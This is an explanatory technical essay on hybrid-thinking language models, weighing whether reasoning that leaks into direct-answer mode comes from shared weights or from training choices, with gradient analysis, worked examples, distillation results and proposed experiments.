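# Separate parameters or better training: what controls how a language model generates

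## The question and the terms it needs

A hybrid-thinking model is a language model with a thinking mode, in which it writes out a long chain of reasoning before its answer, and a direct-answer mode, in which it is meant to answer straight away. The user, or the software around the model, picks the mode. Developers offer both because long reasoning takes time and computing power that an easy question does not need. Alibaba's Qwen3, Google's Gemini and recent DeepSeek models all work this way. In practice, reasoning often appears in answers even when the user has switched it off. Some researchers think this happens because both behaviours share the same weights and interfere with each other, so that only a divided architecture can separate them. Others attribute it to the way developers train these models.

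*Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which Qwen3-8B, a model with about eight billion weights, answers a geometry problem from AIME24, the 2024 edition of a hard American mathematics competition for schools. A triangle with sides AB = 5, BC = 9 and AC = 10 is inscribed in a circle. The tangents at B and C meet at D, and the line AD meets the circle again at P. The length AP is a fraction m/n in lowest terms, and the task is to find m + n. In thinking mode, the model reasoned at length, found AP = 100/13 and correctly answered 113. In direct-answer mode, it left the block reserved for reasoning empty, as it should. But its visible answer contained numbered steps, followed by "Wait" and a statement that the work so far was incorrect, and ended with the wrong result, 51.

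The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, so a worked solution was a reasonable reply in either mode. The failure is the second-guessing, which belongs in thinking mode. The example doesn't show that the second-guessing caused the wrong answer, because it has only one response per mode, and Qwen3-8B solves far fewer AIME24 problems in direct-answer mode anyway (24%, against 63% in thinking mode).

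### Weights, gradients and layers

A language model takes in text split into tokens, which are words and word fragments, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. Software draws one token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers in the calculation that training adjusts.

Training needs a measure of error. For a question x with a target answer y₁, y₂, …, the usual one is the loss

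L(θ) = − Σₜ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where θ stands for all the weights together. The loss is high when the model gives the target answer a low probability. The gradient ∇L has one entry for each weight, and the entry is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. A gradient step moves every weight a little way against its entry:

θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ),

with a small number η, the learning rate, setting the size of the move. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) consists of many such steps on example answers, starting from a model that has already finished its general training. Reinforcement learning also works by gradient steps, but there the model generates its own answers, a reward scores them, and the steps make high-scoring answers more probable.

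Now suppose that one batch of examples teaches thinking, with loss L_A, and another teaches direct answering, with loss L_B. A small step on the first batch changes the second loss by roughly

−η ∇L_A · ∇L_B.

If the two gradients point broadly the same way, the product is positive and practice at thinking also improves direct answering. If they point in opposing directions, the same step makes direct answering worse. The idea that shared weights cause leakage is based on this second case, but the case doesn't prove it. The next batch can repair the damage, and the input x includes the marker that selects the mode. One set of weights can give quite different outputs for different inputs, as it does for French and English prompts, and the formula allows the same for two modes.

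Most current language models are transformers, stacks of similar layers; Qwen3-8B has 36. Each token position carries a vector h, and each layer changes it twice. Leaving out a rescaling step, the two changes are

h′ = h + Attn(h), h″ = h′ + MLP(h′).

Attention (Attn) adds to each position a weighted combination of information from the tokens up to that point. The feed-forward network (MLP) then processes each position on its own. In the Qwen models, it multiplies the position's vector by each of two weight matrices, passes one result through a simple non-linear function, multiplies it entry by entry with the other result, and applies a third matrix. In the designs discussed below, adding a second copy of every MLP makes the model about two thirds larger.

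### How a control token selects a mode

Qwen3-8B turns reasoning on or off according to a control token, a marker in the prompt such as /think or /no_think. It has no separate component for turning reasoning off. It is a dense model, which means it uses all its weights for every input. Attention carries information from the marker to later positions, where it shifts the probabilities of the next tokens according to associations the model has learned.

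The Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes how the largest models learned to switch between thinking and answering directly. The developers first trained a model to reason, then fine-tuned it on a mixture of examples. Some had /think and a full reasoning block, while others had /no_think and an empty block before the response. Some of the thinking examples had no marker, because thinking is the default. In long conversations with several markers, the last one counts. The developers then used reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for obeying the marker and setting off its reasoning correctly, among many other things. They made Qwen3-8B with less compute, by distillation. They fine-tuned it on answers that larger Qwen3 models had written in both modes, then had it generate its own answers and moved its token probabilities towards those of a larger model. If the larger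 model deliberates in its direct answers, the smaller one is trained to reproduce that deliberation too.

The software can also select the mode more firmly by writing the empty reasoning block at the start of the response, leaving the model only the answer to generate. The machine-learning writer Raschka, in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, calls this a "hard" switch and the marker in the prompt a "soft" one. The hard switch fixes only the opening of the response, and the same weights still generate every token after it. Raschka also points out that the tags around the block mark where reasoning begins and ends, so that an interface can hide it, but do not produce the reasoning. A response can therefore follow the format perfectly and still include reasoning in the visible answer.

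### Measuring leakage

Reasoning leakage is deliberation that appears in the output even though the user selected the direct-answer mode. It is commonly measured by the average output length in tokens, usually compared with that of a model that has no thinking mode, and by the number of reflective tokens per answer, a count of words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively". *Path-Lock Expert* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from largely the same group, uses both measures because an answer of any length may contain a lot of second-guessing or none.

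Both measures are rough. *Path-Lock Expert* reports two sets of figures for the unmodified Qwen3-4B in direct-answer mode on AIME24. Answers average 12,506 tokens and 0.17 reflective tokens in one set, but they average 4,636 tokens and 2.54 reflective tokens in the other. Comparisons are therefore safest within a single table.

Another language model, GPT-OSS-20B, also judged whether responses contained reasoning outside the block. It found some in 92–100% of cases, but the two papers differ on what those cases were. Wang and colleagues (2025) describe them as direct-answer outputs in general, while Wang and colleagues (2026) describe them as only the outputs that the word count had already flagged. If the earlier description is correct, the word count misses most of what the judge found. For example, Qwen3-8B produced only 113 reflective words on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems,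 yet the judge reported reasoning in 92% of its answers. Part of that gap probably exists because the judge counted any visible chain of reasoning, while the word list picks up only hesitation.

*Thinking Inertia* (Lei, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses the broader definition. It checks whether a response has any visible text before the final answer, and then whether that text contains at least one step of inference that bears on the question. By this standard a single equation counts as reasoning, however short the response, but "Let me think about this" does not. An empty reasoning block doesn't show whether the response contains reasoning. The paper's tests also found the problem well beyond Qwen3-8B. With thinking disabled, DeepSeek-V4-Flash still wrote out explicit inference in 99.9% of its responses to open-ended questions. The test is stricter than most users would want for mathematics,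 where a few lines of working are part of a good direct answer. A model can fail it completely without showing any leakage in the narrower sense of the opening example.

### What the dispute is about

"Training alone" means changing the examples, the loss, the order of training or the reward, while every behaviour still uses all the weights. "Architectural separation" means that some weights are used for only one behaviour. Separated models also need training, so the dispute is over whether good training is enough without separation.

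An expert is one of several parallel feed-forward networks, only some of which run for a given input. The largest Qwen3 model has 128 experts in each layer, and a learned router picks eight for each token. No expert is reserved for either mode, so both modes can use all of them. Having several experts therefore does not by itself put a model on the architectural side.

Wang and colleagues built Path-Lock Expert to reserve some weights for each mode. Each layer has two feed-forward networks, or experts, one for /think and one for /no_think. A fixed rule selects the expert that matches the last control token in the prompt, and every layer uses that expert for the whole response. θ₁ denotes the thinking experts, θ₀ the direct-answer experts and θ_sh all other weights. On a batch of thinking examples, the gradient with respect to θ₀ is exactly zero because those weights aren't used. The gradient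 with respect to θ_sh, which includes attention, is generally not zero, so batches of both kinds change these weights. The design therefore prevents the two modes from interfering with each other in the expert weights, but they can still interfere in the shared weights.

Such designs range between a fully shared model and two separate ones. Adapters are close to fully shared. In the common low-rank form, a large weight matrix W stays fixed and each mode adds its own small correction BA, the product of a tall thin matrix and a short wide one. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, a correction of rank 16 adds less than 1% more parameters. Mode-specific experts duplicate far more parameters.

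| Arrangement | What each mode has to itself | Weights stored (one dense model = P) | Weights used per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dense model | Nothing | P | P |
| Adapters | Small corrections to some matrices | Slightly more than P | Slightly more than P |
| One expert per mode | All feed-forward networks | About 1.67P | P |
| Two models | Everything | 2P | P |

Wang and colleagues suspect that adapters are too small to separate two opposed behaviours, but they did not test any. *Path-Lock Expert* makes its case for experts more strongly in the abstract, which calls controllable hybrid thinking "fundamentally an architectural problem", than in the conclusion, which calls leakage "partly an architectural problem". The weaker claim is compatible with a large role for training, but the stronger one is hard to reconcile with the group's earlier paper, in which changing only the data and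 training order cut leakage considerably.

### What counts as control

Much of the disagreement also depends on what people want from a switch. The weakest requirement is that leakage be rare on average over some collection of prompts. Whether a switch meets it depends heavily on the prompts, so the same switch can look sound on one benchmark and useless on another. With thinking switched off or set to its minimum, most of the six models that Lei and colleagues tested gave just the answer to roughly 80–100% of yes/no questions and to almost no open-ended ones.

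A guarantee covers every input of a given kind, including untested ones. A fixed routing rule like the one in Path-Lock Expert can guarantee which weights run, but not what text those weights produce. The rule found the right control token in all 37,500 training prompts on which it was checked. The direct-answer expert could still generate "wait", and occasionally did in the published tests.

Removal is a stricter requirement still, because no prompt, and ideally no modest amount of further training, should bring the behaviour back. Developers want this mainly for dangerous knowledge, and much less for a habit of thinking aloud. Removal looks simple with two separate models, because the developer can delete the unwanted one, but the other may have inherited the same behaviour from a common ancestor. With separate experts, deleting one set of networks doesn't remove what the shared attention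 weights learned from the behaviour. A fully shared model has no obvious part to delete, so the developer has to train the behaviour away and then find out whether it is gone or only dormant.

### Five explanations of leakage

The interference explanation is that training on long reasoning changes shared weights in ways that damage direct answering, so the combined model does worse at it than a specialist, a model trained only on that mode. The data explanation is that the training set had too few direct answers, or that its direct answers contained deliberation, which the model learned to reproduce. The optimisation explanation is that some setting of the shared weights would keep the modes separate, but the training run did not reach it because of its order, length or learning rate. The reward explanation applies to reinforcement learning, where deliberating in the visible answer can earn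 a higher score for correctness while the format check covers only the reasoning block. Finally, the habit of deliberating in the answer may come from the starting checkpoint, the saved weights from which fine-tuning began, and later training may have weakened it without erasing it.

These can all be true at once, and the distinctions between them are not sharp. For example, Wang and colleagues proposed in their 2025 "Interference Hypothesis" that when training mixes reasoning and direct-answer examples, the large, dense gradients from the reasoning examples drown out the direct-answer ones. But their intended remedy was to train on reasoning first and add direct answers afterwards, which changes the order of training and leaves every weight shared. They offered the hypothesis as a plausible reading of their results and ran no experiment designed to test it.

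Dividing the weights directly addresses only interference. It doesn't remove deliberation from the direct-answer examples or change a reward that encourages it. It also doesn't remove inherited habits, because both experts in Path-Lock Expert begin as copies of the same feed-forward network and start fine-tuning with any tendency to second-guess that the original had.

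## How to tell interference from data and optimisation limits

Wang and colleagues formalise the interference explanation in an appendix to *Path-Lock Expert*. They compare a dense model, which uses one set of feed-forward weights β for both modes, with their own design, which uses β₀ for direct answering and β₁ for thinking. L₀ is the average loss on the direct answers in the training set, L₁ is the average loss on the thinking examples, and π₀ and π₁ are the fractions of the training set in each group. Training the dense model aims to lower π₀L₀(β) + π₁L₁(β).

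### When one update harms the other mode

Write g₀ and g₁ for the gradients of L₀ and L₁ with respect to β. One gradient step moves β by −η(π₀g₀ + π₁g₁). If the step is small, the direct-answer loss changes by roughly

−η(π₀|g₀|² + π₁ g₀·g₁).

The first term always lowers the loss, since it comes from the direct answers themselves. The second raises it when the two gradients oppose each other. The direct-answer loss therefore goes up when

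g₀·g₁ < −(π₀/π₁)|g₀|².

Gradient conflict is a weaker condition. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020) defines two gradients as conflicting when the cosine of the angle between them is negative, or equivalently when g₀·g₁ < 0. *Recon* (2023) shows that this is enough for a step on one task alone to harm the other. But a step in mixed training also includes the other task's own gradient, so the conflict harms that task only if its effect outweighs that of the task's own gradient.

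Dividing both sides by |g₀||g₁| turns the criterion into a condition on the angle φ between the gradients:

cos φ < −π₀|g₀| / (π₁|g₁|).

With equal numbers of examples and gradients of equal length, the right-hand side is −1, and no step can raise the loss at this level of approximation. If the thinking gradient is five times as long, a step can raise the loss whenever the cosine is below −0.2. So the 2025 hypothesis that reasoning examples drown out direct answers concerns the length of the gradients as well as their direction.

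*Gradient Surgery* also proposed a remedy that keeps every weight shared. When two gradients conflict, the method subtracts from each the part that points against the other, so g₀ becomes g₀ − (g₀·g₁/|g₁|²)g₁. This improved learning in the paper's own tests, but *ForkMerge* (2023) and *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (2023) both found that gradient conflict poorly predicts how well tasks do when trained together.

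### The cost of a compromise

Later steps can undo a harmful one, so the criterion doesn't show that a finished model is any worse. That depends on where training settles. Wang and colleagues approximate each mode's loss near its own best weights β₀* or β₁* by a quadratic,

L_r(β) ≈ L_r(β_r*) + ½(β − β_r*)ᵀ H_r (β − β_r*),

where r is 0 or 1 and H_r, the matrix of second derivatives, measures how steeply the loss rises in each direction. If both modes have the same curvature H, the best shared weights are the weighted average π₀β₀* + π₁β₁*. Compared with separate weights, sharing then adds an average loss of

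½ π₀π₁ (β₀* − β₁*)ᵀ H (β₀* − β₁*).

The penalty grows with the distance between the two optima and with the curvature along the line between them.

Suppose a model has a single weight β, with H = 2, and the best value of β is 0 for direct answering and 1 for thinking. The two losses, measured from their minimums, are β² and (β − 1)². If they are weighted equally, the shared weight settles at 0.5 and each loss is 0.25 above its minimum, which matches the formula.

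Suppose a thinking answer has 5,000 tokens, a direct answer has 500, and the software adds up the loss over all tokens. The thinking examples then make up ten elevenths of the total, and the weight moves to 0.91. The direct mode loses 0.83, while the thinking mode loses 0.01. The average loss per token is only 0.08, so a developer watching only that figure would not notice how badly the direct mode was doing.

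| Arrangement | Weight | Loss in direct mode | Loss in thinking mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared, modes weighted equally | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Shared, loss summed over tokens | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.01 |
| Shared, direct answers weighted nine to one | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Separate | 0 and 1 | 0 | 0 |

Counting each direct-answer token ten times restores the equal weighting and cuts the direct mode's loss from 0.83 to 0.25. A larger weight improves direct answering only by making thinking worse. Reweighting therefore removes only part of the harm here, while separating the parameters removes all of it.

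The effect of answer length depends on how the training software computes the loss. Wang and colleagues present the effect as a heuristic for training in which the loss grows with the number of tokens. In their own training, no batch mixed the two modes. If the software averages the loss over the tokens in each single-mode batch, a batch of long answers counts no more than a batch of short ones, and the ten-to-one imbalance disappears.

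The example also shows that gradient conflict alone doesn't determine whether the next step harms direct answering. The product of the two gradients is −0.64 at both β = 0.2 and β = 0.8. With equal weighting, the next step harms direct answering at 0.2, where the threshold is −0.16, but improves it at 0.8, where the threshold is −2.56.

### A shared network can read the mode

The penalty exists because the one-weight model has to give the same output in both modes. A hybrid-thinking model doesn't, since the control token is part of its input. Let the target output be 0 in direct mode and 1 in thinking mode, with squared error as the loss, and add a mode bit m that is 0 for direct answering and 1 for thinking. The model now calculates

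output = β + γm.

With β = 0 and γ = 1, both losses are zero. One formula with one set of weights has computed two different functions.

The result doesn't depend on having a separate weight for thinking. γ could be seen as one, because in direct mode it multiplies zero and direct answers never change it. But if the mode signal s is −1 for direct answering and +1 for thinking, examples of both kinds change both weights. The two behaviours are as different as before, and output = β + γs fits both targets with β = γ = ½. The gradients of the two losses are then multiples of (1, −1) and (1, 1), so their dot product is always zero and they never conflict.

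Training can also take steps that harm one task and still reach a solution that harms neither. In the version with m, if training starts from β = 0.3 and γ = 0, the first gradients are (0.6, 0) for direct answering and (−1.4, −1.4) for thinking. Their dot product is −0.84, which is below the threshold of −0.36, so the first step makes direct answering worse. Gradient descent with a small learning rate still ends at β = 0 and γ = 1, because the combined loss is bowl-shaped and that point is its only minimum.

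In a transformer, attention brings information about the control token to the feed-forward network. The network can then use that information, through entry-by-entry multiplication, to strengthen some outputs and suppress others. Experiments are needed to determine whether a network of a given size has enough capacity to do this well for both modes.

Wang and colleagues conclude that a dense model incurs the penalty if the best feed-forward weights differ between modes, but their appendix doesn't show that these weights differ. They also assume that the control token affects the separated model's answer only by selecting the expert, though they acknowledge that the shared layers of a real model may process the token too. A dense model has no expert to select, so under the same assumption it could not distinguish the modes.

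### What a lower training loss does not settle

With the other weights held fixed, the best separated model has a training loss at least as low as that of the best dense model, whatever the control token does. This is because a dense model is a separated model in which β₀ and β₁ are equal. But training may not find the best weights, and the comparison covers only the training examples. On new questions, an expert trained on half of the examples may do worse than a network trained on all of them.

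Wu, Zhang and Ré (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning*, studied this trade-off in a simple setting. Several linear regression tasks share a matrix with r columns, and each task has its own small output vector. If r is at least the number of tasks, there is a best solution in which every task has the weights it would have learned alone. The tasks then don't interfere with one another, but they don't help one another either, so a task with few examples overfits as it would alone. When r is smaller than the number of tasks, they can help or harm one another.

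Sharing a layer across six text-classification tasks helped some tasks and hurt others in a small recurrent network. The best shared layer had a width of 100, while the best single-task layers had a total width of 1,205. Sharing raised average accuracy from 82.6% to 85.1%, but accuracy at classifying types of question fell from 85.7% to 78.7%, and one other task had a smaller drop. Each task had its own output layer. Hybrid-thinking models don't have these separate layers, so the result applies to them only loosely.

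The same paper shows that the data can cause harm even when the model stays the same. The researchers built a target task and two possible partner tasks. Both partners had the same true weights, which were very close to the target's (a cosine of about 0.96), and the shared part of the model had room for only one direction. One partner's inputs varied along the same directions as the target's, and the other's varied along different ones. Training with the first partner improved the target task, while training with the second made it worse until that partner had many more examples, after which it helped too. A drop in one mode after joint training therefore doesn't by itself show that the weights are the cause.

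The usual measure of such a drop is the negative transfer gap, which *A Survey on Negative Transfer* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2020) takes from earlier work. It is the test error on a task after training with the additional data, minus the test error after training without it. A positive gap means the additional data did harm. The survey lists four possible causes: the difference between the two kinds of data, the training algorithm, the quality of the additional data, and the quality of the task's own data.

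### Distilling several specialists into one model

A more direct way to find out whether shared weights can hold several behaviours is to train a specialist for each and then teach one model to imitate them all. In multi-teacher on-policy distillation, the student model answers a prompt, and the specialist for that kind of prompt calculates its own probabilities at every token of the student's answer. The loss at each position is the reverse KL divergence,

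Σ_v p_S(v) log[p_S(v) / p_T(v)],

where p_S(v) and p_T(v) are the probabilities that the student and the specialist give to each possible next token v. It is zero when they agree. The student learns from situations that its own choices lead to. Fine-tuning on a teacher's finished answers lacks this property, as *Open-MOPD* (2026) points out.

DeepSeek has applied the method to a model with three selectable reasoning modes (no thinking, high effort and maximum effort). According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company trained separate specialists for different amounts of reasoning, using a different length penalty and context window for each mode. It then distilled more than ten specialists, covering various domains, into one student. DeepSeek says this largely avoids the losses that often come with averaging weights or with reinforcement learning on a mixture of tasks.

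Even so, Lei and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V4-Flash still reasoned in almost all its open-ended responses with thinking disabled. Distillation may still have worked as intended. If the non-thinking specialist also wrote out its reasoning, the student correctly copied a habit that came from the specialist's training. Running the specialist on the same prompts would show whether it has this habit. Developers can run this test before merging any specialists, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) mentions this advantage for its own pair, one for agentic tasks and one for helpfulness and safety. DeepSeek-V4 is also a mixture-of-experts model, so its modes may have come to rely on partly different weights without anyone assigning them.

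*MOPD* (2026) reports that MiMo-V2-Flash, a Xiaomi model with 309 billion parameters, matched or exceeded the relevant specialist teacher on most benchmarks. The specialists covered mathematics, code, instruction following, software engineering and tool use. This is good evidence that one model can acquire much of the abilities of several specialists. However, *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) shows that the best teacher for some benchmarks was the student itself before distillation, so a match there shows only that distillation did not reduce its performance. Modes are also a harder case than subjects, because /think and /no_think can accompany the same question, whereas a mathematics prompt looks different from a coding prompt.

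A student model can fall short for reasons other than limited capacity. *MOPD* gives an example with Qwen3-30B-A3B as the student and a much larger Qwen3 model as the teacher. The student scored 45.6 on one benchmark when trained with a policy-gradient version of the loss, but 0.9 with a version that compares only the most probable tokens. The student and the teacher were the same in both runs, so the failure came from the training method.

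Balance between the teachers also matters. *Beyond Teacher Assignment* (2026) found that students at three sizes gained little of the mathematics specialist's advantage. The instruction-following specialist's feedback had several times the spread and dominated the updates. Rescaling each specialist's feedback by its spread improved the result, and fixed weights close to the measured ones worked about as well. Most of the gain came from reducing the weight on the instruction-following feedback. This is another form of the token-length problem in the worked example, and reweighting again helped while all the model's parameters stayed shared.

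Merging models by averaging their weights differs from joint training, so its results are weak evidence about joint training. Averaging can work well when the models specialise in different subjects. In *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026), a plain average of specialists in five multimodal domains scored as well before any further training as the base model did after 200 distillation updates. Averaging does badly at combining thinking and non-thinking modes. *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models* (2026) averaged a thinking branch and a non-thinking branch of OLMo-3-7B, an open model, and the merged model behaved almost identically under both prompts. Training one shared model on a mixture of both modes restored a clear difference between short and long answers.

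The mode-bit example suggests why. When a specialist trains on only one mode, the bit m never changes, so the specialist doesn't have to use it. The thinking specialist could learn β = 1 and γ = 0, and the direct specialist β = 0 and γ = 0. Their average is β = 0.5 and γ = 0, which gives 0.5 in both modes. Training on both modes together forces the model to use the bit. *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) describes averaging a thinking and a non-thinking model, then fine-tuning the result on prompts that each have an answer in both modes. It reports far fewer format errors and easier switching.

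### Ten tests and their predictions

The table below lists what each of the five explanations predicts if it alone is true. A "gap" means the combined model leaks more in direct mode than a specialist trained on the same direct answers. A "separated model" has separate weights for each mode.

| Test | Interference | Data | Optimisation | Reward | Inherited habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist ceiling on matched data | Gap | No gap, both leak | Gap | No gap if both had the same reward | No gap, both leak |
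| Dense baseline on identical data, against a separated model | Dense model leaks more | Both leak alike | Dense model leaks more until its recipe improves | Both leak alike | Both leak alike |
| Equal added parameters, with routing that ignores the mode | Much smaller gain than routing by mode | No gain | Possibly as much gain as routing by mode | No gain | No gain |
| More data of both kinds | Gap remains | Less leakage if the new direct answers are clean | Gap may shrink with longer training | Little change | Leakage falls slowly |
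| Larger model | Gap shrinks | Leakage remains | Unclear | Leakage remains | Leakage remains |
| Loss balanced by tokens | Direct mode gains, thinking loses | Gain only if direct answers were scarce | Direct mode gains, thinking holds steady | Little change | Leakage falls somewhat |
| Changed order of training | The later mode gains, the earlier one loses | Little change | Some order reaches both specialists' level | Little change if the same reward comes last | Less leakage if direct answers come last |
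| Distilling two specialists into one shared model | Student falls short of at least one | Student copies the direct specialist's leakage | Student matches both | Student copies leakage that the reward taught | Student copies leakage that the specialist inherited |
| Swapping experts | Behaviour follows the expert | Direct expert leaks under either token | No clear prediction | Direct expert leaks under either token | Both experts deliberate under either token |
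| Dividing different layers | Gain depends on the layers | No gain | Gains disappear with a better recipe | No gain | Leakage survives every division |

The specialist ceiling and the dense baseline can't distinguish interference from poor optimisation, because both explanations predict that the combined model does worse. Either could therefore explain why a separated model leaks less than a dense one, however large the difference is. Distilling two specialists into one student and enlarging the model are more informative tests. If the student matches both specialists, the weights had enough capacity for both, and the earlier training run didn't use it.

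Comparisons that use matched data also need careful interpretation. Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a hybrid model, a thinking specialist and a direct-answer specialist from the same base, each on 80,000 examples. In thinking mode, the hybrid was about as good as the thinking specialist. In direct mode, it was more accurate than the direct specialist, but its answers were much longer. Sharing parameters therefore hurt brevity but improved accuracy, probably because the extra deliberation helped the hybrid solve problems. The comparison also matched the total number of examples. If the hybrid's 80,000 were split evenly between the two modes, it saw only half as many direct answers as the direct specialist, which could account for some of the leakage of deliberation into direct mode.

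*Path-Lock Expert* includes a similar comparison, in which the separated model performed about as well as two specialists trained from the same base. The comparison doesn't include a dense model trained on the combined data, so it doesn't show whether separation was necessary. The only shared-weight model was made by averaging the two specialists, and it was never trained on both modes together. Small differences in such comparisons also mean little. AIME24 has 30 problems, so in a single run one problem is worth 3.3 percentage points.

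The test with added parameters controls for size because a second feed-forward network makes a model larger, and the extra weights could help by themselves. A fair control also has two experts, but assigns questions to them by a fixed rule unrelated to the mode, so that each expert learns both modes. Wang and colleagues checked that the separated model gives exactly the same outputs as the original before fine-tuning. That check doesn't replace this control, because extra weights can only start to help once training begins.

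Swapping experts means running the thinking expert on a /no_think prompt, or the reverse. The shared attention layers still receive the original token, so the swap shows which part of a separated model controls the behaviour. Training may put a behaviour in an expert simply because the expert is there, so the swap can't show whether a dense model would have had trouble.

### What would refute each explanation

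Even one dense model that matched both specialists in accuracy, length and leakage would refute the claim that shared weights can't hold both modes, provided it started from the same checkpoint and trained on the same examples for each mode. This would refute the claim for models of that size or larger, but a smaller model might still lack the capacity. Interference doesn't explain a particular model's leakage if a specialist trained on the same direct answers leaks just as much.

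The data explanation fails if a specialist trained on plentiful, clean direct answers doesn't leak deliberation but the combined model does. Wang and colleagues removed every direct answer that contained a reflective token, but this filter misses any deliberation that uses none of the listed words.

Poor optimisation is the hardest explanation to rule out, because there is always another training recipe to try. It becomes less likely if distillation, balanced losses and several training orders all leave the same gap, and a larger shared model then closes it. If developers already have a shared model that behaves well in both modes, they can run a sharper test by continuing ordinary training from it. If the model stays well behaved, the original run had failed to find such weights. If it starts to leak again, the training loss itself favours leakage, and better optimisation wouldn't help.

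The reward explanation fails for a model that leaked just as much before reinforcement learning began. A model that never had reinforcement learning isn't necessarily a counterexample, because it may have been trained, as Qwen3-8B was, on answers from another model that did.

If fine-tuning produces as much leakage from a checkpoint that never deliberates as from one that does, an inherited habit can't be the main cause. The best test would compare two checkpoints that share the same pretraining and differ only in whether they then learned to reason at length. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Path-Lock Expert from several checkpoints, and the leakage that remained afterwards rose with the starting checkpoint's tendency to deliberate. However, the checkpoint that deliberated least came from an older Qwen generation and was nearly twice as large as the others, so habit wasn't the only difference.

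## Training alone: recipes for hybrid-thinking models

Qwen3's largest models first learned to reason through fine-tuning on long worked solutions and reinforcement learning on 3,995 problems with checkable answers. The developers then fine-tuned them on a mixture of thinking examples and direct answers, a stage they call thinking mode fusion. The reasoning model wrote the thinking examples, and the developers kept the ones that passed their checks. Training on these examples required little change in how the model already reasoned, so most of the new material was in the direct answers.

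The developers tested Qwen3-32B after each stage. In conversations with markers inserted at random, its score for choosing the right mode was 88.7 out of 100 after fusion and 98.9 after a final round of reinforcement learning. A model that chooses the right mode can still have leakage between modes. Accuracy on AIME24 in thinking mode fell from 83.8% to 81.9% after fusion and to 81.4% at the end. The developers suspect that training on a wider range of tasks caused the drop.

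### Four changes to the training

In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, Wang and colleagues trained hybrid models on a smaller scale to see which parts of the training affect leakage. They started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, two older models with no thinking mode. All the training questions were about math. The long answers came from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and the short ones from NuminaMath, a collection of problems with solutions.

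The first factor was the amount of data. With roughly equal numbers of thinking and direct examples, increasing the total from 20,000 to 140,000 cut the average length of Qwen's direct answers on MATH500 from 2,214 tokens to 776, compared with 609 for the original model. Accuracy rose slightly in both modes.

The second was the share of direct answers. With the total fixed at 80,000 examples, changing the ratio of thinking examples to direct answers from 2:1 to 1:2 cut the length from 1,121 tokens to 761. A ratio of 1:4 gave 789. Between the two extremes, thinking accuracy on AIME24 fell from 31.3% to 20.6% for Qwen and from 19.3% to 5.3% for Llama. These results don't support Wang and colleagues' description of thinking mode as largely unaffected.

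That loss looks like interference, but with a fixed total, every added direct answer also replaces a thinking example. The experiments on amount and share can be combined to separate these effects. The table lists all seven Qwen runs by their approximate number of direct answers. (The runs with nominally equal numbers actually had about five thinking examples to four direct ones.)

| Direct answers | Thinking examples | Direct-answer length, MATH500 | Thinking accuracy, AIME24 |
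|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 | 11,000 | 2,214 | 18.3% |
| 18,000 | 22,000 | 1,438 | 19.3% |
| 27,000 | 53,000 | 1,121 | 31.3% |
| 36,000 | 44,000 | 1,086 | 27.7% |
| 53,000 | 27,000 | 761 | 25.0% |
| 62,000 | 78,000 | 776 | 36.0% |
| 64,000 | 16,000 | 789 | 20.6% |

The length of direct answers depends mostly on how many direct answers the model trained on, and hardly at all on the number of thinking examples. The last two runs had almost the same number of direct answers in training and produced direct answers of about equal length, although one had nearly five times as many thinking examples. Direct answers in the corresponding Llama runs averaged 781 and 803 tokens. Thinking accuracy mostly rises with the number of thinking examples. On these mathematics tests, each mode therefore seems to have had too little of its own data rather than been harmed by the other's.

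This is some evidence against the Interference Hypothesis, which holds that gradients from reasoning examples overwhelm the training signal from direct answers. If so, five times as many reasoning examples should have made the effect stronger. The comparison isn't decisive, because the run with more reasoning examples also had more training steps, which may have compensated. One direct test would be to keep the examples and their order fixed and scale down only the gradients from reasoning.

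The third factor was whether both modes trained on the same questions. At 40,000 examples, giving each mode its own questions shortened Qwen's direct answers from 1,438 tokens to 943, with almost no change in accuracy. At 80,000, it shortened them from 1,086 to 885, but accuracy fell from 63.2% to 56.1%. Llama's answers on MATH500 barely changed. Using separate questions nearly doubles the number of different questions for the same number of examples, so the greater variety could explain the shorter answers.

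The fourth was the order of the training examples. In two-phase training, the model learns first from thinking examples alone and then from a mixture, much as Qwen3 did. With 20,000 examples, Qwen's direct answers averaged 870 tokens on MATH500, against 2,214 when the examples were mixed from the start, and 1,847 against 5,654 on AIME24. Thinking accuracy stayed about the same. Llama benefited less consistently. With 20,000 examples, its direct answers became slightly longer on MATH500 but about a third as long on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

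### What the final recipe changes

Wang and colleagues compared two-phase training on 140,000 examples with mixed training on 80,000. They kept the questions paired, using each one twice, to get a larger training set. On MATH500, direct answers shrank from 1,086 tokens to 586, and the count of "wait" and similar words fell from 5,917 to 522. Accuracy stayed at about 63%.

The comparison changes the amount of data and the order of training together, but the earlier experiments include the two missing combinations.

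| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Direct-answer length, MATH500 | Direct-answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed, 80,000 examples | 1,086 | 63.2% |
| Mixed, 140,000 examples | 776 | 63.9% |
| Two-phase, 80,000 examples | 640 | 51.9% |
| Two-phase, 140,000 examples | 586 | 63.6% |
| Original Instruct model | 609 | 75.0% |

The change in order produced most of the reduction in length. With 80,000 examples, it also lowered accuracy by 11 points, but the larger training set made up that loss. The original model was more accurate than any of the four and about as brief as the best of them, so its weights could already produce short, accurate answers before the hybrid training. The short solutions in the training set may have been poor examples of direct answering.

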